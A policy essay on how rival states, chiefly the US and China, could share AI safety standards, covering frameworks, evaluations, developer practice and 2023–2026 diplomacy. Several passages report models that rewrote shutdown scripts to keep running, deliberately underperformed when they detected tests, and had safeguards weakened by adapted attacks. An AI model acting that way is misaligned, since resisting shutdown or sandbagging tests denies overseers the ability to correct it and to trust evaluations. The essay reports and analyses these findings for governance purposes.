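# How far rival states can share AI safety standards

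## What it means to share a safety standard

An AI safety standard is a requirement or agreed practice that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. States that compete over AI have a mixed interest in each other's standards. The United States would probably like Chinese AI to be less capable than its own, but it gains nothing if Chinese AI is less safe, at least where the danger could reach Americans. China is in the same position with American AI. "Sharing standards" can mean very different things, and whether the two countries could share some standards depends on exactly what one would give the other.

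### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a report with a Chinese writing group and a Cambridge researcher among its leaders, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. This agreement helps because two governments that used the term for different models would not be following the same rule.

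An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from helping people do harm or doing harm itself. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or they can add a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

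Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability, and its developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. A company can therefore lose part of its lead just by letting customers use its model.

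### Rules, methods, results and artefacts

When a diplomat and an engineer both call for shared safety standards, they may mean different things. The diplomat is often thinking of a rule, which states what developers must achieve, such as keeping thieves away from their model weights. The engineer may be thinking of a method, which is a way to meet the rule or to test whether someone has met it, such as a procedure for limiting and logging who has access to the weights. Both differ from a result, which is what a test or an incident showed, for instance that an intruder got in through a contractor's account. They also differ from an artefact, which is a thing one can copy and use, such as the access-control code, a set of test questions, or the weights of a model.

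*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, separates rules from methods in slightly different words. A shared protocol can specify outcomes to achieve or procedures to follow, and they judge that protocols suit governments better when phrased as outcomes. Agreeing only on the outcome also lets rival governments use their own methods and keep them secret. The drawback is vagueness, since each government can also decide for itself that it has reached the outcome.

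Test results vary a good deal in how much they reveal. A developer might publish the fact that a model passed but keep secret the full record of every prompt that got past the model's safeguards.

How states share a standard also matters. In the loosest arrangement, they exchange nothing and each side adopts the same rule separately. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI without setting up any joint work.

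A government or company can also share a standard by publishing it. By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protective measures a company intends to use as its models grow more capable, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Publishing a document makes it available to criminals and every other state as well as the rival, and the publisher cannot take it back.

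In a confidential exchange, one government tells another about a weakness or an incident, and the recipient promises not to disclose it. That promise protects the sharer less between rivals than it would between allies.

Finally, two sides can work jointly, which Bucknall and colleagues call collaboration. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), together evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found it significantly less capable at hacking than the latest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Because the two allies published the finding, a reader in Beijing could learn the result without having taken part in the work. Joint work usually passes on the most, because people who run a test together explain things to each other that no document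 contains.

These degrees are not strictly ordered. Publication reaches far more people than a confidential exchange, but governments tend to publish only what they would let anyone read, so in practice they share more sensitive material confidentially.

The World Internet Conference suggests that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results, where one country accepts another's test in place of its own. It reasons that evaluations of the same model can reach different conclusions if they use different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks. A regulator can therefore learn little from a foreign pass mark without knowing how the testers arrived at it.

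### One rule, taken down the scale

A one-line rule, such as that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, can involve much more than its wording. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in the year before February 2026, after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Suppose one country has worked for some time on preventing such help and is deciding how much to tell a rival.

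Sharing a safety standard can begin with the rule alone, such as a rule that AI models must not help terrorists with virology. Proposing this rule reveals almost nothing, since the rival already assumes that no government wants AI to teach terrorists virology. But the rule also provides little protection, because "help" could mean anything from explaining what a virus is to correcting a failed experiment. Two honest governments could apply it to the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

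A threshold makes the rule precise. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when a risk exceeds it. The two countries might agree, for example, that a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model once it makes people without specialist training much better at certain laboratory planning tasks. Both countries would then act at roughly the same point. Sharing the threshold also shows the rival how much risk the sharer tolerates, and the rival may guess from it how capable the sharer's own models are.

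A threshold is of little use to a country that cannot tell when a model has crossed it, so the next thing to share is the test method. One candidate is the uplift study, in which testers give one group a task and access to the model, give a comparison group the same task with, say, only the internet, and measure the difference in performance. The meaning of the result depends on who counts as a novice, how long participants have, what tasks they attempt, and whether testers switch off the safeguards. The World Internet Conference wants evaluations to distinguish a model's inherent harmful capabilities from the risks that remain once safeguards are in place. A model could have dangerous capabilities but pose little risk with its safeguards on. A rival that has the test method can find dangers in its own models that it would otherwise have missed. It also learns what the sharer's testers look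 for, from which it may infer what they overlook, and it gains a way to measure a dangerous ability, which it could use to increase that ability.

Sharing the test questions saves the rival months of work by scarce specialists and lets both countries run the identical test. But this is also where the shared information itself starts to become dangerous, because a good question set concentrates on the points where a would-be weapon maker gets stuck, and so reveals which steps are hard. Bucknall and colleagues single out evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as an area that involves sensitive national security information.

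Test questions also become less useful as they spread. If they end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident, the model's score rises and the test no longer measures what it did. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by roughly 8 to 10 months where the test data were private, but by only 4 to 6 months where they were public. Training on leaked questions could explain the difference, or the private tests may instead measure different skills. Even this uncertain evidence gives testers a reason to keep their questions private.

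Besides the questions, a state can share the failures, meaning the particular requests that drew dangerous help from a particular model. This can be the most urgent warning a rival receives, because models built in similar ways may share a weakness, and the rival's engineers can check for it the same day. But until the sharer has repaired its own model, the rival can also use those requests to misuse it.

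The last thing to hand over is the filter that fixes the failures. A rival that installs a working filter gets protection without having to discover how to build one. If it also receives the filter's code and weights, it can run a private copy and test attacks on it as often as it likes without the sharer noticing. An attack that beats the copy may well beat the original. And because the filter's makers had to train it to recognize dangerous material, a skilled analyst may be able to extract some knowledge of what that material looks like.

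Each step from the bare rule to the filter gives the rival more potential protection and reveals more about the sharer. Moving from a rule to a threshold reveals little and removes a lot of ambiguity, whereas moving from a method to the actual questions reveals much more. The protection is only potential because a rival that receives a filter but doesn't use it is no safer than before.

A country can reduce some of these drawbacks by sharing less. It could keep its test questions secret, run them on the rival's model and report only the score. The rival would then have to open its model to foreign testers, which shifts part of the exposure to the rival.

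### Why share with a rival at all

The basic reason to share a safety standard is that a rival's accident can hurt you. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that AI systems developed in one country can shape outcomes around the world. An epidemic that began with help from a Chinese model would spread beyond China. Criminals who steal the weights of a badly guarded American model can also strip out its safeguards and use it against targets in any country, and no Chinese safety rule would have prevented the theft.

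States hold back mainly because a rival's gain may be their loss. Help that makes a rival's AI safer may also make that AI stronger or easier to deploy, or may reveal something about the helping state's own systems. These risks are a nuisance between friendly states, but between states that regard AI as a source of military and economic power, they can be enough to block a proposal that would have made both safer.

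The United States and China are the main case because both reasons apply most strongly to them. Siddiqui and colleagues describe them as the leaders in AI investment, research, development and deployment, together accounting for most of the world's progress in the field. A rule would therefore cover most frontier development if both countries followed it, but would miss a very large part if either ignored it. Both have expressed concern about the risks of AI, as ABC News reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues found that researchers in the two countries work together more than those of any other pair of countries, on subjects including AI safety, but that the two governments cooperate much less.

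Their models are also close, months apart on two different measures. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The figure means that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score on a combined index of benchmarks 93 days before that date. The comparison excludes unreleased models, and other measures give wider gaps. CAISI evaluated an older Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier.

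A gap that short strengthens both reasons. If American testers find a dangerous ability in a new model this winter, Chinese developers may well have a model with the same ability by the summer, so a warning would reach them while it was still useful. But when the leader is only a few months ahead, sharing a method that saves its rival a few weeks of work shortens that lead noticeably.

Rival states are unlikely to share everything, but sharing nothing leaves each exposed to the other's mistakes. They might manage a baseline, the smallest set of AI safety rules that each would accept and follow. Which measures belong in it, and what marks its limit, the point beyond which a state would rather leave its rival less safe than tell it more?

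## What makes a safety measure part of a common core

Proposals for a baseline usually start from a core of safety measures that no sensible government would oppose, but they define that core in different ways. Some include whatever prevents a catastrophe that would cross borders. Others include only what already appears in every party's rules. Still others include the measures each state would take for its own sake, even if its rival did nothing.

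All of these definitions of a common core include keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. They differ on much of the rest of AI safety, including cyberattack tools, fairness, privacy and political content, so the choice of definition largely determines how much the core could cover.

### Choosing by harm

Under the harm definition, a measure belongs to the core if it prevents catastrophic damage that would spread beyond the country where it began. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier models, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at a single incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law counts only damage that arises in certain ways, including through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries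 out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, gives a similar list of four risks for the whole world: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The article presents these risks as undisputed, though it concedes that the last is the most debated.

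Biological misuse fits the harm definition best. An engineered pathogen could spread from any country to any other, and no government gains when a terrorist has one. Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, would also be grave and hard to contain. But experts disagree about how likely it is, so two governments could accept the harm definition and still disagree about how much to spend on prevention.

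Fairness measures fall outside the common core. A hiring model that discriminates against women does real harm, but mostly in the country where employers use it. The same is true of most privacy violations.

Cyberattack tools easily pass the harm test, but states want them for themselves. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the company instead set up a programme to help other organisations secure their systems, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Washington later restricted the Mythos 5 model to approved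 American users. Such limits keep an attack tool away from criminals but also from China, and a Chinese official might reasonably wonder which of the two is the main purpose.

The harm definition also depends on who is judging, as with political content. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that China's national AI safety framework aims to guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A government that lists social stability alongside human survival may see a forbidden political answer as a serious harm, while the American government would not. The parties therefore have to agree which harms count before they can use the definition.

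### Choosing by overlap

One way to avoid arguing about which harms count is to look at what governments and companies have already written. In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues did this for the United States and China by collecting 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and reading them in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

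They went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance each discussed, using categories adapted from an archive at Georgetown University. Two of them then independently rated the overlap in each category and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

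Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate on bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy. This is nearly the opposite of what the harm definition would include. The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality, which each can regulate without the other's help, and less about capabilities that could kill many people.

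The overlap behind the "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities varies by risk, though. It was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. Both sides worried about AI-written malware and the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human oversight, but far more American discussion of them.

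They recommended separate conversations for separate subjects. The two governments would discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would keep to the safety of commercial products, discussing reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. Companies could work together on labelling AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues could take up newer ideas such as using AI to test AI.

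The American half of the study relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and point to continuity between administrations in other areas, such as standards-setting. Even so, if a president can remove much of the overlap by rescinding one order, the overlap on a given date is a weak foundation for a lasting agreement. Chinese texts have also changed. A 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the passage. Then in September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from China's most influential AI standards body, covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

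More rules have appeared since. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, followed Framework 2.0 a year later with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a more detailed standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. In Europe, companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety and security chapter sets out how makers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. New York has followed California with its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

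| Text | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control | Testing before release | Incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Weapons misuse (2.0); spread of cyberattack ability and attacks by autonomous agents (3.0) | A principle since 2.0; 3.0 describes models that resist shutdown or deceive testers | Encouraged | Encouraged; separate 2025 guidelines grade incidents by severity | Guidance, not binding |
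| China: generative AI standard | Help with weapons is not a separate item among its 31 risks | Not among the 31 risks | Test bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly | Left to other rules | In effect since November 2025; companies must meet the regulator's standards to launch |
| EU: code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | One of four risks every signatory must assess | Required, with a report to the EU's AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary to sign; the duties behind it are law |
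| California: SB 53 | Weapons help; autonomous cyberattacks and some other serious crimes | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and a summary with each new frontier model | Within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Large developers publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

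Apart from China's generative AI standard, every text covers both weapons and loss of control. Framework 3.0 is specific about concerns that safety researchers in San Francisco would recognise. It describes models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

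The governments that would have to make a deal have less in common than the table suggests. California and New York do not negotiate with China, and the US federal government has no law comparable to theirs. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, as GCSP notes. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that members of Congress had introduced three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them yet law. China's framework is not binding either, so the two national governments overlap mostly in texts that companies do not have to follow.

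The incident rules are also less useful to a rival country than they look, because each law requires reports to go to the state's own authorities. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline are easy to reconcile, but the Chinese government would not learn of an American accident through these rules, however short the deadline.

Deciding which models the rules should cover is a further problem. GCSP sees governments converging on a threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations in training, together with capabilities well beyond earlier models. The number is attractive because it is easy to state, and SB 53 already uses 10²⁶. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations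 to train. A rule triggered only by that number would miss such models. Capability is a better trigger, but the parties would need a common way to measure it.

### Choosing by self-interest

MacCarthy and Schonander would have rival states adopt safety measures without bargaining over them. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side adopts a test or a safety procedure only because the other has agreed to. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In their view, each country had its own reasons for that policy and did not make it depend on the other. If the common core is defined by self-interest, it consists of measures like this.

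Suppose a safety measure costs a country *c* and prevents harm worth *a* to that country and *b* to its rival. The country will adopt the measure alone if *a* > *c*. If the rival faces the same numbers, both countries gain from adopting it together whenever *a* + *b* > *c*.

A measure that costs 10 and saves its adopter 12 belongs to the self-interested core, because each country will adopt it whatever the other does. Suppose instead that the measure saves the adopter 7 and the rival 7. If both adopt it, each receives 14 in protection for a cost of 10 and comes out 4 ahead. But a country that skips the measure while its rival adopts it gets 7 without paying anything. Each is therefore tempted to leave the work to the other, so the measure is not in the core, even though both would be better off if both adopted it.

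The self-interest definition is attractive because countries have little reason to cheat on measures they would take anyway. But it excludes measures that mostly benefit other countries, which are the ones where an agreement would change behaviour most. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that talks are useful even when both countries would act anyway, because each can learn to do it better. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange testing methods and ways of reducing risk, with regular updates. Their initial list covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Only cyberattacks and weapons also appear on GCSP's list.

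How much rival states think they give up by adopting a safety measure depends partly on what each believes about the other. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders who cannot see what the rival is doing "will understandably assume the worst". A three-month safety test is a bigger sacrifice for a government that thinks its rival is skipping the test to get ahead. Deliberately slowing development is an extreme case. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, but neither agreed to slow development, as Lee notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

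Most governments would pay for protection against biological misuse out of self-interest, because their citizens could die. The same should be true of protection against loss of control, since no government wants AI that it cannot stop. How much a government does about loss of control depends on how likely it thinks the danger is. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential state think tank, treated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. A government that thinks the danger is unlikely could sincerely favour human control and still spend little on it.

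Self-interest supports only some limits on AI cyberattack tools. Each state wants to stop criminals from using AI to attack its hospitals, but also wants to keep a capable attack tool for its own agencies. Fairness and privacy rules pass the self-interest test in a sense, because governments adopt them for domestic reasons, but neither country needs the other's rules. Controls on political content fail, because China would impose them in any case and the United States would not.

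### A working definition

All three definitions have problems. The harm definition cannot settle whose idea of catastrophe counts. The overlap definition is broad enough to include user transparency, and it can change with a new president. The self-interest definition excludes the bargains that would help most. It seems best to start from the harm definition and add a condition that none of the three quite includes, that each state wants the others to take the measure. Core safety then means measures against harms so grave and so likely to cross borders that every state wants every other state to take them.

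Americans and Chinese people have the same reason to want each other's models to refuse to help people make a dangerous pathogen. Each country also benefits if the other's systems remain under human control. Fairness and privacy are important too, but for the purpose of a common core they are domestic matters.

Cyberattack tools show how core safety differs from the baseline. A ban on cyber weapons might count as core safety, since each country would be glad to see the other give them up, but it cannot enter a baseline because neither would accept the ban for itself. A baseline could include keeping attack tools from criminals and terrorists, and preventing models from launching attacks that nobody ordered. The overlap and self-interest definitions are useful when choosing rules for the baseline, because overlap in existing texts is evidence that a government will accept a rule, and self-interest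 helps predict which rules will survive without much checking.

### Whether "safety" means the same thing in China

The two countries may be using the word "safety" for different aims. *Anquan*, the Chinese word translated as "safety", also means security, and in Chinese policy it includes the security of the political system. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see a consensus.

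Its main evidence is China's generative AI standard, which requires companies to protect against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" top the list, including undermining national unity and endangering national security. A set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's recommended some alongside government-sponsored ones.

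In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI safety pledge that some Western analysts read as a sign of convergence. Ten of them also contributed to the standard, so when they promise safety testing, they may mean testing how their models handle questions about Taiwan as well as pathogens.

Framework 3.0's list of AI safety risks includes certain countries' use of technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials regard their export controls as a way to protect national security. If the two governments agreed to reduce "AI safety risks" in general, China could claim that the United States had promised to sell it chips.

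States can build a common core around specific risks instead of the word "safety". For example, they can require developers to test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon without taking a position on Taiwan or export controls. A Chinese company can follow that rule while also censoring its model.

This reply is largely right, but "mass persuasion", which GCSP includes among the undisputed risks, is a bad choice of name. Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese discussion of it as a dangerous capability, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that could mobilise the public. A Chinese safeguard against "persuasion" could easily be what an American would call censorship.

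Two states can name the same risk but test for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a CAICT benchmark that grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security". A test built on that idea checks whether the model produces forbidden text. The American approach at the time was to test whether the model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still fail the American one by helping a would-be poisoner solve laboratory problems. A shared rule therefore has to specify both the risk and the outcome that the test should measure.

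Chinese concerns seem to be moving towards American ones. Thorbecke, citing Concordia AI's annual report on China, describes a shift in focus from what AI systems can say to what they can do as agents become common. Zhou Bowen, the chair of China's AI safety standards group, has suggested that countries explore recognizing each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the political rules are still more binding. Before launching a model in China, a company must file it with the internet regulator and meet the regulator's standards. The frameworks that cover catastrophic risks are only guidance, and a revision of the cybersecurity law added no binding duties for AI developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports.

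### How far developers practise the core

Thorbecke reports that five of ten leading Chinese developers released safety evaluations alongside at least one model over the past year, a count she credits to Concordia AI. Concordia AI published its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026, according to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

A much lower figure appeared in October in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story about a study by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It matched a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

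The two counts are compatible. Concordia AI counted companies over one year, and a company qualified with a single tested release. SemiAnalysis counted every release over almost six years, starting when few developers anywhere tested for catastrophic risks. The count of nine models is the most relevant to a baseline that requires testing before release, and it is very low. However, the study covers only Chinese companies, so it does not show how far they trail American ones. Companies may also have run tests they did not publish.

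ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025, and that its tests of Chinese models have found high risks, but most of the published results do not name the model. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked safeguards against cyber misuse. Anonymous results can show a regulator that there is a problem, but a foreign government cannot tell from them which model to worry about.

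American practice is uneven too. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and later released a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading companies, gave failing grades only to Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Safety practices can evidently differ as much between companies in one country as between countries.

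DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside evaluation and let the evaluators publish it without a veto, which few Chinese developers had done before. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, almost the same risks as the EU code. Concordia AI found that the model was less dangerous than the strongest models in all five areas and substantially safer than its predecessor. The model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

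The safeguards were weaker. When testers adapted their attacks to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of relevant cases without external guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test. The assessment also falls short of testing before release. If "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, as it seems to, the assessment came out more than three months after the model. The guardrails protect only people who use the model through a service that has them, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

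## What rival states have agreed so far

No treaty on AI binds both the United States and China. Since November 2023 they have made only non-binding declarations, summit announcements and remarks to journalists. These are still evidence of the minimum both governments accept, because a government that dislikes a promise can usually keep it out of the text. The source of each promise matters, since some come from both governments and others from one official in a television interview.

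### Before 2026

The United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, after which each country would write its own policies. The declaration contains no threshold, test or deadline.

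The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed commitments, but China did not join the ministerial statement. The most precise promises came from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy any model it could not keep below them. This rule is much better than Bletchley's, but each company chooses its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them. Zhipu's signature also doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

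Elsewhere, the United States and China have taken different positions on AI agreements, though in 2024 each supported the other's resolution at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy AI outside the military, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024, but China did not. In February 2025 China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, and the United States refused. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but issued no joint statement.

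The firmest and narrowest promise of this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, it was the first such agreement between them, and it followed months in which China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks. The promise required little change from Washington, because the Biden administration had put a similar prohibition in its national security policy a month earlier.

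The Lima statement provides no way to check compliance, and it covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret radar data, classify it as an attack and recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to accept or reject that recommendation would still formally be in control.

### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders were discussing "guardrails" for AI and that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (News Central TV, *Trump Says China Offered Help on Strait of Hormuz*). The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

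Observers disagreed about how much the May summit achieved. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals of any kind. A contributor to the DigiChina *Forum*, published at Stanford University, thought the summit had, less visibly, begun to build institutions for dealing with mutual vulnerabilities. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. On AI, though, the summit produced only an intention to talk.

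Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, with the next meeting possibly in about two months. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

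Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China had called the accusation groundless. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the two sides could take up distillation and AI weapons in later meetings, once they had built some trust. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them.

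Xi then came to Washington for a state visit, and both governments announced results as it ended. The American text was the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, released late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese State Council confirmed the agreements on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both, and they are nearly the same:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
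|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The substance of the two announcements matches, which is good evidence that both governments accept it, but the terms differ. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement nevertheless used "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*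 (2026) of that date.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so someone who didn't know about Trump's usage could think that "SI incidents" excluded accidents with today's models. The Chinese wording clearly covers those accidents. If the governments ever write a fuller agreement, they will need a definition that means the same in both languages.

Neither passage requires anyone to test a model, fix one or delay its release. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

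### Trump's objections and Bessent's promise

Trump's remarks around the September summit cast doubt on how far he wanted to cooperate with China on AI safety. Earlier that month, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Xi left, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

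The September agreements remained in place after the October remarks, and Bessent was promoting them again within weeks, which suggests they meant something. Trump seems to object to measures that would slow American companies down, which a dialogue and an alert line do not do. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

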